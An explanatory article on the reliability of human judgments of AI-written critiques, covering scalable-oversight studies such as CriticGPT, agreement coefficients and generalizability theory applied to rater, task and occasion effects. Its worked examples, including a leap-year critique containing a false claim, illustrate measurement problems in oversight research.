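# How reliable are human judgments of the quality of AI-written critiques?

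## What raters of AI-written critiques are asked to do

A critique is a text that points out problems in a piece of work, such as a bug in a program, an omission in a summary or a bad step in a proof. AI developers train language models to write critiques, often of text or code that another model produced, and pay people to judge which critiques are good. The critic is the model or person that writes the critique, the answer is the work being critiqued, and the rater is the person who judges the critique. A task consists of a question and an answer to it, and may have several critiques.

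The judgments matter because developers use them to train critics and to decide which of two critics is better. But ratings also differ for reasons unrelated to the critiques. Some raters are stricter than others, some answers are harder to assess, and the same person may decide differently a month later. Researchers can measure how much of the variation comes from each source.

### One answer, two critiques

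Suppose a model is asked which years are leap years and replies that every year divisible by 4 is one, so 2028, 2032 and 2100 are all leap years. The reply is wrong about 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. One critic writes, "The rule fails for century years, so 2100 is not a leap year. Nor is 2032." Another writes, "The answer does not mention that the extra day is 29 February." A rater may be asked which critique is better, when the first catches the important error but wrongly says that 2032 is not a leap year, and the second is true but nearly useless.

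A reader who knows the calendar will take the correction about 2100 and ignore the rest, but one who doesn't know it and trusts the critic will fix one error and pick up another. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with a buggy program in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They worked at OpenAI on a code critic called CriticGPT, and they addressed the problem by having raters score several features of a critique separately.

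The right choice also depends on what the critique is for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the trade-off into a formula for OpenAI's later code reviewer, which should make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

When engineers read the critic's comments, some missed bugs are accepted to keep false alarms rare. When the critic only supplies an automatic signal for training a code-writing model, over-sensitivity is accepted. Which of the two leap-year critiques is better could therefore depend on their use, and a rater who does not know the use has to guess it.

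### Where the ratings go

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works only as far as people can tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, tries to extend that ability by giving people AI help, such as an AI critic. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), puts amplified oversight first among its measures against misaligned models.

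Critics can also be trained with RLHF. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of each answer, had contractors rate them, fitted a reward model to the overall quality rankings, and optimised the critic against that model. They also used the reward model to help choose among 28 sampled critiques per answer when running the finished critic. A bias that raters share, such as a preference for long lists of complaints, can therefore affect both the critic's training and the selection of its output.

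Ratings are also used to compare critics. The same team turned scores into pairwise preferences and summarised them as Elo ratings, as used in chess. If critics A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's predicted chance of winning a comparison is 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The evidence for a critic in daily use is less formal. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to their reviewer's comments were positive, though this counts only people who chose to react. They also report that authors inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of comments.

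Finally, judgments of critiques bear on whether people can rely on AI help when judging AI. A critic helps only if the person using it can reject its bad advice, which some evidence suggests is hard. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On questions that the model got wrong, panels of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed (62.5% against 61.7%). The comparison is observational and candidate answers are not critiques, so the result only suggests a possible risk with critics. The kind of help also seems to matter. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that fact-checkers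 over-relied on an AI's explanations, confidence and labels, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Why judging a critique looked easier than judging the answer

Using AI-written critiques to help people evaluate work depends on what *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) calls a key assumption, that evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original work. For example, checking a reported bug takes less effort than finding it. In one of the paper's artificial tasks, the answer assigns true or false to each variable in a long logical formula made of clauses that must all hold. The critique names one clause that fails, and a person can check it by looking up three values and ignoring the rest of the formula.

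They also drew an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. If people must demonstrate solutions, they can teach a model only what they can solve. They can supervise harder problems if they only need to recognise a good solution, and harder ones still if they only need to recognise a valid critique. An answer then counts as good if no critique of it exists that a person would recognise as valid.

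In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the case, concerning answers that nobody can check as a whole. A person may be unable to certify a 50-page proof but can often decide whether one step follows from the one before. Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers come with short evidence of error that a person can verify from a local excerpt, and they exclude subjective evaluation. A verified error shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that no critic so far has proved it wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, offers the related hypothesis that in many fields it may be easier to find the flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one.

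Raters have to decide more than whether one alleged error is real. They also have to judge whether the critique missed something serious, which requires searching the answer for serious flaws, the job the critic was supposed to make easier. McAleese and colleagues expected contractors to struggle with this and with obscure claims, so they had the contractors plant known bugs in much of the code. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

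Even a one-sentence critique can be hard to rate. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken, though it sounds right, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes, and the moral content comes in with the second. Three human experts gave the critique 0.2 or less out of 1 for correctness, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave it 1.0. Each rating of a short argument like this one took the experts about 5 to 15 minutes.

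*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered a question from scratch. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third set read two critiques along with the original answers, then gave their own answer. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for the first task, 83% for the second and 91% for the third, and each took about 15 minutes per question.

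That is encouraging, but the later participants could see more of other people's work. A majority vote among five plain answers, which takes about as much total effort as one critique of critiques, reached 82%, so pooling could account for roughly 16 of the 24 points gained. On civil-service questions, the vote reached 84% and the critique of critiques 86%. The gains were also less consistent when AI wrote the material. On an English test with a larger model, people scored 67% when critiquing its answers and 64% when judging its critiques. All of these experiments measured whether participants got the exam question right, and none required them to say which critique was better. When Saunders and colleagues did ask raters to compare critiques, the raters agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers.

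### How raters record a verdict

In the simplest format, raters give a yes-or-no judgment. Saunders and colleagues showed each rater a passage, questions about it, a model's answer and 8 to 16 critiques of that answer. The rater marked whether each critique was helpful, meaning that it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. In some rounds, raters also marked which critiques were clearly helpful, to separate these from nitpicks.

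For CriticGPT, contractors rated each critique on scales from 1 to 7 for whether it caught a particular known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a fake problem, and for how concise it was. A 4 means "I'm unsure", so a 4 for fake problems means the contractor was unsure whether the critique contained one, not that it contained a moderate number. The conciseness scale, however, runs from worst to best *relative to the other critiques on the screen*, so a 6 on one task may not reflect the same quality as a 6 on another.

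This last scale is close to a ranking. The contractors saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They chose this design because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across separate ones.

Cooper and colleagues ask raters to score critiques from 0 to 1 overall and on separate measures, including how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, and how correct its claims are. Four raters judged one critique of an argument for approval voting almost entirely correct (0.96 to 1.00) but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall. Two of them gave the same overall score of 0.35, though one scored it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength and the other 0.34 and 0.94. Because raters divide credit between centrality and strength so differently,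 the dataset's creators advise multiplying the two scores rather than using either alone.

Other studies ask raters to judge each criticism in a critique separately. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, which took 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The team avoided a single overall rating to see on which of these points AI and human reviewers differ. Marro and colleagues ask only whether a single alleged error is upheld, rejected or unresolved.

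Applied to the leap-year answer, the formats give quite different records:

| Format | Century-year critique | 29 February critique |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no helpfulness | Yes, unless the false claim disqualifies it | Depends on the rater's tolerance for nitpicks |
| 1 to 7 by attribute | High for catching the flaw, high for a fake problem | Low for catching the flaw, high for a nitpick |
| Ranking | First or second, depending on how the rater weighs a falsehood | The reverse |
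| Single criticisms | 2100: correct and significant. 2032: incorrect | Correct, at most marginally significant |

Raters who score criticisms one at a time don't have to decide how many true findings make up for a false one, but anyone who wants to train a critic or rank two of them still has to.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is the extent to which a rating would come out the same with other acceptable raters, tasks or occasions. Validity is the extent to which it reflects what its users want to measure, here roughly whether the critique is true and important. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Raters who always prefer the longer critique would likewise agree perfectly, but their agreement would be no evidence that the longer critiques were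 true. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, because averaging reduces random error but not a bias they all share.

A full account of reliability splits the variance of ratings into components for critique, rater, task and occasion. Many studies report something simpler, a coefficient of agreement. The plainest is percent agreement, the share of critiques to which two raters give the same label:

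pₒ = matching labels / critiques rated.

Cohen's kappa corrects this share for the agreement that the two raters' labelling habits would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Chance agreement, pₑ, is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products. Suppose two raters label the same 100 critiques as helpful or unhelpful. They agree on 70 helpful ones and 10 unhelpful ones, and split on the other 20, ten in each direction, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each rater used "helpful" 80 times, so pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When raters choose between two critiques and pick each side about half the time, chance agreement is about 50%, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.5.

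Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same critique, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be calculated with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a 1 to 7 scale it can count 2 against 3 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 7.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which keeps the coefficient from dropping sharply when most critiques get the same label:

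AC1 = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀), with p꜀ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1).

K is the number of labels and πₖ is the share of all ratings that used label k. For the 100 critiques above, p꜀ is 0.32 and AC1 is about 0.71, nearly twice the kappa for the same data. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and gives the share of their variance that comes from differences between critiques:

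ICC = V(critiques) / (V(critiques) + V(error)).

The intraclass correlation coefficient has several versions. They differ in whether they count a strict rater's lower scores as error, and in whether they measure the reliability of a single rating or the higher reliability of an average of several ratings.

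## Theory: separating critique quality from rater, task and occasion

The intraclass correlation puts everything other than differences between critiques into a single error term. It can show that ratings are noisy, but not how to reduce the noise. If the noise comes from one rater's odd tastes, rating more tasks will hardly help, and if it comes from the choice of tasks, adding raters will hardly help. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out at length in a 1972 book, divides the error by source. It was developed in educational testing, where a student's mark depends partly on which questions came up and who did the marking, and it applies to critiques with little change.

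### A model of one rating

Suppose several raters score several critiques of each of many answers, then score them all again a month later. Each critique belongs to only one task, so statisticians call critiques *nested* in tasks. Every rater scores every critique in both sessions, which makes raters and occasions *crossed* with critiques. A single score X is then a sum of effects:

X = μ + t + c:t + r + o + tr + to + ro + cr:t + co:t + tro + cro:t,e

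Here μ is the overall mean, t the task, r the rater, o the occasion, and c:t means "critique within task". An interaction such as tr is the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of task and rater. The e stands for slips and anything else the model leaves out. Each effect averages zero, and if the effects are uncorrelated, the variance of X is the sum of their variances, V(t) + V(c:t) + V(r) and so on, which are called the variance components.

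| Component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| V(c:t) | Critiques of the same answer differ in quality, as the average rater sees it |
| V(t) | Critiques of some answers score higher across the board, perhaps because the answer has an obvious flaw to point out |
| V(r) | Some raters are more severe than others |
| V(tr) | A rater marks down every critique of one answer, for example because the rater thinks the answer was right |
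| V(cr:t) | Raters lastingly disagree about which critique of an answer is better |
| V(o), V(ro) | All raters, or particular ones, grow stricter or more lenient between sessions |
| V(to), V(co:t) | Opinion shifts for everybody about all critiques of an answer, or about one critique |
| V(tro), V(cro:t,e) | A rater reacts differently to an answer or a critique on the day, or makes a slip |

The rater-by-critique component, V(cr:t), includes differences in both taste and knowledge. In the leap-year example, two raters may differ in taste, giving different weight to the false claim about 2032. A third may prefer the century-year critique because he believes that 2032 isn't a leap year. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether raters differ in taste or in knowledge.

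Researchers often drop the task from the model and pool all critiques, which is a mistake if critiques of the same answer resemble each other. In *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn of the equivalent problem for people grouped in clusters: if the analysis ignores the grouping, the reliability estimates for both individual and cluster scores are biased. Few studies have data for the full model, though researchers have estimated parts of it for paper reviews at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2022.

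### What counts as signal depends on the decision

None of these components is error in itself. Suppose a developer wants to choose the best of several critiques of one answer, and the same raters score all of them in one session. A severe rater lowers every score equally, and so does a rater who dislikes the answer, so neither affects the order. The signal is V(c:t), and the only errors are those that can change the order. Leaving occasions aside for now, the share of signal in the average of n_r raters' scores is the generalizability coefficient:

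V(c:t) / (V(c:t) + [V(cr:t) + V(cro:t,e)] / n_r).

Now suppose the developer shows an engineer only critiques that score at least 5 out of 7. A good critique can then miss the bar because it drew a severe rater. Severity and the rater's view of the answer now count as error, while V(t) joins the signal, because the critique's own level matters. This gives the dependability coefficient:

[V(t) + V(c:t)] / (V(t) + V(c:t) + [V(r) + V(tr) + V(cr:t) + V(cro:t,e)] / n_r).

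The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a judge who awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s. The two may rank everything identically, in which case their difference harms only decisions that depend on absolute scores.

Much of V(c:t), which is the signal when choosing a critique, is noise when ranking critics. A developer who wants to know which critic is better in general learns little from the fact that one of them wrote an excellent critique of the leap-year answer.

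### Estimating the components and planning with them

A G study (G for generalizability) estimates the components from a set of ratings. In the simplest case, several raters all score the same critiques of one answer. The critiques' average scores differ partly because the critiques differ in quality and partly because each average still contains some noise. Analysis of variance estimates the noise from how far individual scores depart from what the critique averages and rater averages predict, then subtracts it:

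V(critiques) = (MS(critiques) − MS(residual)) / n_r.

MS (mean square) is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. In an invented example, five raters produce a mean square of 2.00 for critiques and 0.75 for the residual. V(critiques) is then (2.00 − 0.75) / 5 = 0.25, and the residual variance is 0.75. So a quarter of the variance that affects how one rater ranks the critiques reflects the critiques themselves.

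A D study (D for decision) then uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be. It divides each component by the number of conditions the design averages over: task components by the number of tasks, rater components by the number of raters, and components containing both by the product of the two numbers.

Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), analyzes data from a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying a rock or finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters scored every student's work on each task. The variance between students was .298, but the variance from the student-by-task interaction was larger, at .493. The student-by-rater interaction was zero to three decimals. The generalizability coefficient was .73 with five tasks and three raters, and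 .82 with ten tasks and one rater, even though the second design used ten ratings per student instead of fifteen.

The same data show that agreement between raters can mislead. Brennan points out that correlating two raters' scores on a single task counts the student-by-task interaction as signal, because both raters saw the same performance. With the Californian variance components, this correlation would be (.298 + .493) / .939, or about .84. But as a measure of the student's general skill in science, one rater's score on one task has a coefficient of only .298 / .939, or about .32. Similarly, two raters can agree closely about one critique even if their scores are a poor measure of the critic's general skill.

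### Ranking critics

Suppose each of several critics writes one critique of every answer, and every rater scores every critique. Writing m for the critic (usually a model), a score is

X = μ + m + t + r + mt + mr + tr + mtr,e.

V(m) is the variance of the critics' long-run averages, which is what the developer wants to know. V(mt) is large when different critics do well on different answers. It also includes chance variation, because a language model asked to critique the same answer again would write a somewhat different critique. V(mr) reflects raters' lasting preferences for particular critics, such as one that writes long lists of complaints.

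The developer averages each critic's scores over n_t tasks and n_r raters and compares the averages. The t, r and tr effects are the same for all critics, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from another. The other effects do not cancel, but they shrink, since the average of n independent effects has 1/n of the variance of one. Each critic's average contains n_t different mt effects, n_r different mr effects, and one mtr,e effect for each of the n_t × n_r ratings. The coefficient is therefore

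V(m) / (V(m) + V(mt)/n_t + V(mr)/n_r + V(mtr,e)/(n_t × n_r)).

Stanford AIMS Lab use the same formula for language models that answer benchmark questions and get scores from raters.

This worked example uses the invented variance components V(m) = .05, V(mt) = .20, V(mr) = .05 and V(mtr,e) = .70. The developer can collect at most 100 ratings per critic, and anyone who rates one critic's critique of an answer also rates the other critics' critiques of that answer.

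| Design | Error from tasks | Error from raters' preferences | Remaining error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one rater for all of them | .002 | .050 | .007 | .46 |
| 20 tasks, the same five raters on each | .010 | .010 | .007 | .65 |
| 100 tasks, a different rater on each | .002 | .0005 | .007 | .84 |

Every design has 100 ratings per critic, so the remaining error is the same in each. With a single rater, that rater's liking for a critic affects all 100 scores and never averages out. Even with unlimited tasks, the coefficient could not exceed .05 / (.05 + .05) = .50. With five raters, individual preferences partly average out, but each answer takes five ratings, so the budget covers only 20 answers, and a critic may be lucky in which ones are chosen. Using a different rater for each of 100 tasks averages over both 100 answers and 100 people.

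The Spearman–Brown formula, the usual shortcut for predicting the benefit of a longer test, would overestimate the gain here because it assumes that all error shrinks as the test gets longer. It would predict a rise from .46 to .63 if the single rater scored 200 tasks instead of 100, whereas the full formula gives .48. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) gives the same warning with a milder example, in which doubling the number of essay prompts raises a coefficient from .74 to .82, not to the predicted .85.

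With the same invented components, the coefficient also depends heavily on the decision being made. If five raters score the critics' critiques of one answer, the coefficient for choosing the best critique is (.05 + .20) / (.25 + .75/5), or about .63. The coefficient for using the same scores to decide which critic is better in general is .05 / (.05 + .20 + .01 + .14), or about .13.

Machine translation offers a partial test of whether real ratings behave like this. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. They drew many simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the original.

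Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document, rather than assigning translations freely, roughly doubled this rate for English–German. With the total number of ratings fixed, rating documents once each also worked better than rating half as many twice, and both results fit the formula.

Another result conflicts with the formula, under which concentrating the work on fewer raters can never help if the number of tasks stays the same. Rankings for English–German were more stable when raters had equal workloads, but rankings for English–Chinese were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. Riley and colleagues attribute the reversal to unusually noisy ratings of individual Chinese documents, and recommend equal workloads along with clear guidelines and training. Their raters were experts, so the advice may transfer poorly to crowd workers judging critiques.

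### Fixed and random raters

The figure of .46 for a single rater assumes that this rater stands in for others who could have done the job, which makes the rater facet random. If the developer only wants to know which critic this person prefers, and would use the same person in any repeat, the facet is fixed. The rater's lasting preferences, V(mr), then count as signal rather than error, and the coefficient rises to (.05 + .05) / (.05 + .05 + .002 + .007), or about .92.

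So the same 100 ratings can have a reliability of .46 or .92. Both numbers are correct, but .92 only supports a claim about one person's judgment. A company with a permanent expert panel could reasonably treat its raters as fixed when it checks whether a critic has improved by the panel's standards. It could not use the higher number to argue that outside programmers would agree. Brennan thinks it is almost always better to treat raters and tasks as random. If they are the only facets in a study, they cannot both be fixed, because nothing could then vary between repeats and the error would be zero by definition.

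Researchers face the same choice when language models are the raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated scores from three models, each using four versions of the rating instructions, for 120 requests written by learners of English. The generalizability coefficient was .93 if the three models stood in for other capable models and .98 if they were the only ones of interest. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at .91 to .94, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because a single run had a coefficient of only .74 when its scores had to generalize to other models and prompts. Averaging five runs raised this to .78, while using three models once each raised it to .87.

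### What a side-by-side comparison cancels

Developers often ask a rater which of two critiques of an answer is better. Much of the appeal is that, under the model, subtracting one of the rater's scores from the other removes everything that affected both equally: the rater's severity, mood that day and opinion of the answer, and the difficulty of the task. The four-at-a-time scoring used for CriticGPT has the same advantage as long as the researchers compare only scores given on the same screen.

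A comparison of two critiques still reflects the real difference in quality, the rater's particular taste or ignorance, and inconsistency in the rater's judgment. It also reflects any habit of favouring whichever critique comes first, since that habit helps only one of the two. Randomising the order stops the habit from favouring a particular critic, but the habit still adds noise. Comparison also discards the level of the scores, so picking the better of two useless critiques produces the same record as picking the better of two excellent ones.

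How often should two raters pick the same critique? Let ρ be the correlation between their score differences. For raters working in one session, it equals the generalizability coefficient for choosing a critique with a single rater:

ρ = V(c:t) / (V(c:t) + V(cr:t) + V(cro:t,e)).

If the score differences follow a bivariate normal distribution centred on zero, and each rater picks the critique with the higher score, their expected agreement is

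1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

We can see why by picturing a random point in a plane and two lines through the centre, one for each rater. Each rater prefers critique A if the point is on one side of their line and critique B if it is on the other. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), which shrinks as the correlation ρ approaches 1. The raters disagree only if the point lands in one of the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(ρ)/π of the plane. The agreement rate is therefore 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which equals the formula above.

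| Correlation ρ | Expected agreement between two raters | Expected agreement of one rater with a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| .25 | 58% | 67% |
| .50 | 67% | 75% |
| .71 | 75% | 82% |
| .95 | 90% | 93% |

The last column uses √ρ in place of ρ because a very large panel's average contains almost no noise. A rater therefore agrees with the panel more often than with another individual rater. With ρ at .25, as in the invented example, agreement between two raters is only eight percentage points above chance. If two separate groups of five raters each averaged their scores, the averages would correlate at about .63, and the groups would pick the same critique about 71% of the time.

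The 75% agreement that Saunders and colleagues reported for comparisons of critiques would correspond to a ρ of about .71 under this formula. This is only approximate, because the distribution may not be normal and raters may have seen many pairs with an obvious winner. If one critic is usually much better than the other, the differences are not centred on zero, and agreement rises even if the raters are no more discerning. Agreement rates from different sets of pairs are therefore hard to compare.

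### Why one session hides the effect of time

Most studies collect each rating once, so they cannot separate occasion effects from other effects. If all raters view a critique more favourably in the week they rate it, perhaps because the bug it describes has just been in the news, the effect looks like quality, so V(co:t) inflates V(c:t). A rater who is unusually strict that day looks like a generally strict rater, so V(ro) inflates V(r). And if a rater would have preferred the other critique a month later, the study records a difference between raters that may be only inconsistency, because V(cro:t,e) is confounded with V(cr:t).

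Educational researchers ran into this problem when measuring student performance. They had concluded that the choice of tasks was the main weakness of practical science tests, but Cronbach and others pointed out that students had usually done each task only once. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* re-analysed the evidence and found that part of the apparent student-by-task variance came from an interaction between student, task and occasion. In *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science* (Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue, 2000), eighth-graders took two tests on electric circuits twice, about a month apart, and counting occasion as a source of error lowered the estimates of dependability.

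In those studies the students' work could change between sessions, but with a critique only the judgment can change. The studies show how the variance can go undetected, but not how much of it to expect in ratings of critiques. Measuring that requires the same raters to score the same critiques again, ideally after they have forgotten their earlier scores. Even then, Brennan notes, it is hard to separate the effect of time from changes in the raters or subtle changes in their instructions and training.

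If one person rates a critique k times in separate sessions, their passing reactions average out but their lasting preferences do not. Leaving aside shifts in everybody's opinion, the error that affects the order of the critiques is V(cr:t) + V(cro:t,e)/k. If k different people rate the critique once each, that error is [V(cr:t) + V(cro:t,e)]/k. A rating from a new person is therefore at least as useful as a repeat rating from the same person, provided that the new rater is equally careful.

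### Limits of the model

The model is for scores on an evenly spaced scale, but many ratings of critiques are yes-or-no labels. Suppose 90% of raters would mark each critique in one half of a set helpful, and 70% would mark each critique in the other half helpful. The difference between the halves is clear, but it accounts for only .01 of a total variance of .16, so a single label has a reliability of about .06. Most of the remaining variance comes from reducing each judgment to a yes or a no.

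Shares of variance also depend on how common each label is and on the scale of the analysis. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement about particular responses made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale, although the ranking of the components stayed the same. A share estimated in a study where nearly all critiques are helpful therefore should not be applied to a study where half are.

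One remedy is to model a continuous opinion behind each label, with cut-off points that may differ between raters. In *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data*, Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove map discrete ratings to such a scale, then split the variance into components. Rasch models, which adjust scores for who gave them, belong to the same family.

A study with 3,000 critiques and three raters can estimate differences between critiques well but still provide almost no information about how much raters in general differ in severity. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in severity between three models was .077, with a 95% confidence interval from .020 to 4.136. Crowdsourced studies have more raters, but each critique usually goes to only a few of them. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark note in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation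 Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that earlier guidelines for choosing a coefficient did not discuss such incomplete designs.

Somebody has to decide who counts as an acceptable rater, because no calculation can settle it. In Brennan's module, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters, while another might be interested in high-school teachers. A reliability coefficient for one group may be of little use to someone interested in the other. For critiques of code, the choice might be between contractors and the people who maintain the program. A narrow choice tends to raise reliability because similar people agree more. A narrow choice of tasks can also raise it. A developer could test critics only on slight variations of one programming exercise and get a high coefficient that applies to hardly anything else. Brennan calls the general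 problem the reliability–validity paradox.

A bias that all acceptable raters share is harder to notice, because the statistical model treats it as signal. Kishore built a preference for long responses into the simulated language models but not into the simulated human raters. The language models' average scores still correlated at .88 with the humans' average scores, and the overall means were almost identical. Only a separate analysis of length exposed the bias, which added 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of length.

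### Whether disagreement is error

Calling V(cr:t) an error may seem unfair to the raters. A security engineer and a beginner can reasonably prefer different critiques of the same program, because the engineer needs to know about an obscure vulnerability and the beginner needs to know why the program won't run. If a developer averages their scores, the highest-scoring critique may be one that neither of them wanted. On this view, the disagreement reflects what different people need, and a method that averages their scores measures the wrong thing.

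In generalizability theory, "error" means uncertainty about what other acceptable raters would have said, not that a rater is mistaken. A developer who has to release one critic for everybody faces that uncertainty. If the developer can release separate critics for security engineers and beginners, the type of user should become a fixed facet. Differences between the two groups then count as signal, and only disagreement within each group counts as error.

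That seems a good reply where somebody has recorded each rater's group. It works less well for a reward model trained on pooled preferences, which will tend to reflect the larger group's taste without anyone having chosen it. Adding more raters would not change this. In one of Messing's datasets, nine people judged how favourable chatbot responses were to different countries. Their agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of .38), but the average of all nine ratings had an intraclass correlation of .85. Such an average is a fairly repeatable summary of opinion among people like these nine, but it does not show whether the dissenters had a good reason to disagree.

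Repeat ratings can help show whether a preference is a considered view. If a rater prefers one critique today and the other next month, with no new information, there is little reason to treat either verdict as a considered view. A stable preference might be one, but it might also come from a repeated mistake. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that 2032 is not a leap year may favour the same critique every time, and someone would have to check the fact to tell that this is a mistake rather than a difference in taste.

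## Contractors and crowd workers rating AI-written critiques

Most teams that build AI critics measure agreement between raters as a quick check on their data, so they report it briefly and use different coefficients. They still consistently find that two raters usually agree on whether a critique mentions a particular bug, but often disagree on whether it found the most important problem or which of two critiques is better.

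### Yes-or-no labels

Saunders and colleagues hired contractors by the hour to judge critiques, mostly of summaries. The contractors, all fluent in English, made nearly 47,000 yes-or-no judgments of helpfulness. To monitor them, the researchers generally gave about 5% of tasks to ten contractors each and compared their rankings, so most labels probably each reflect one contractor's opinion.

In one published sample, a model was asked what was strange about a story and answered that it was about a world with an eighth day. Several critiques criticized the answer for leaving out the story's "Transitioners". The contractor marked as helpful a critique that said the answer *could* mention them, but marked as unhelpful two that said it *should*. In another sample, three critiques pointed out that "principals" should be "principles", and all three were marked helpful.

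Contractors saw all the critiques of an answer together, so the mixed verdicts on the Transitioners probably came from one person in one sitting. That contractor may have found "should" too strong, or may have had no settled view. Two samples are weak evidence, but larger studies find a similar difference between matters of fact, such as a misspelling, and matters of judgment, such as an omission.

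The researchers also checked whether critiques that contractors accepted were valid. Some contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries and noted the flaw they had hidden. Others then looked for flaws, with or without a list of AI-written critiques. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the list and 27% without it. The summary writers considered 71% of the critiques submitted with AI help to be valid, compared with 73% of those submitted without it.

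So the AI help didn't make contractors noticeably more gullible. But in both conditions, the contractor who had written the summary rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that another contractor had thought worth submitting. The summary writers weren't neutral judges, because although they knew about the flaw they had planted, they may have been slow to admit to others they had made by accident.

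### Agreement with and without a known bug

The contractors who rated critiques for CriticGPT reported a median of five years' Python experience. They had to explain their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of their work (a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks). Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output that had received a low rating. They agreed clearly more often when the code contained a planted bug that the rating form described. On this code, they agreed most about whether a critique had caught the planted bug, and less about questions such as whether it contained nitpicks or had missed anything severe.

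Part of the disagreement about overall quality comes from how the researchers counted ties. When a contractor gave two critiques the same score, the researchers picked a winner at random, so two contractors who both rated the critiques as equally good counted as agreeing only half the time.

A planted bug can raise agreement by making the critiques more different, because some catch the bug and others miss it. It can also do so by giving all raters the same knowledge. Suppose the signal has a variance of .25 and the noise .75, so that two raters choose the same critique 58% of the time. If the planted bug raises the signal to .75, agreement rises to 67%. Agreement rises just as much if the description of the bug instead cuts the noise to .25, because raters no longer have to work out whether the bug is real. In the first case, the comparison is easier, but the raters are no better at judging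 critiques.

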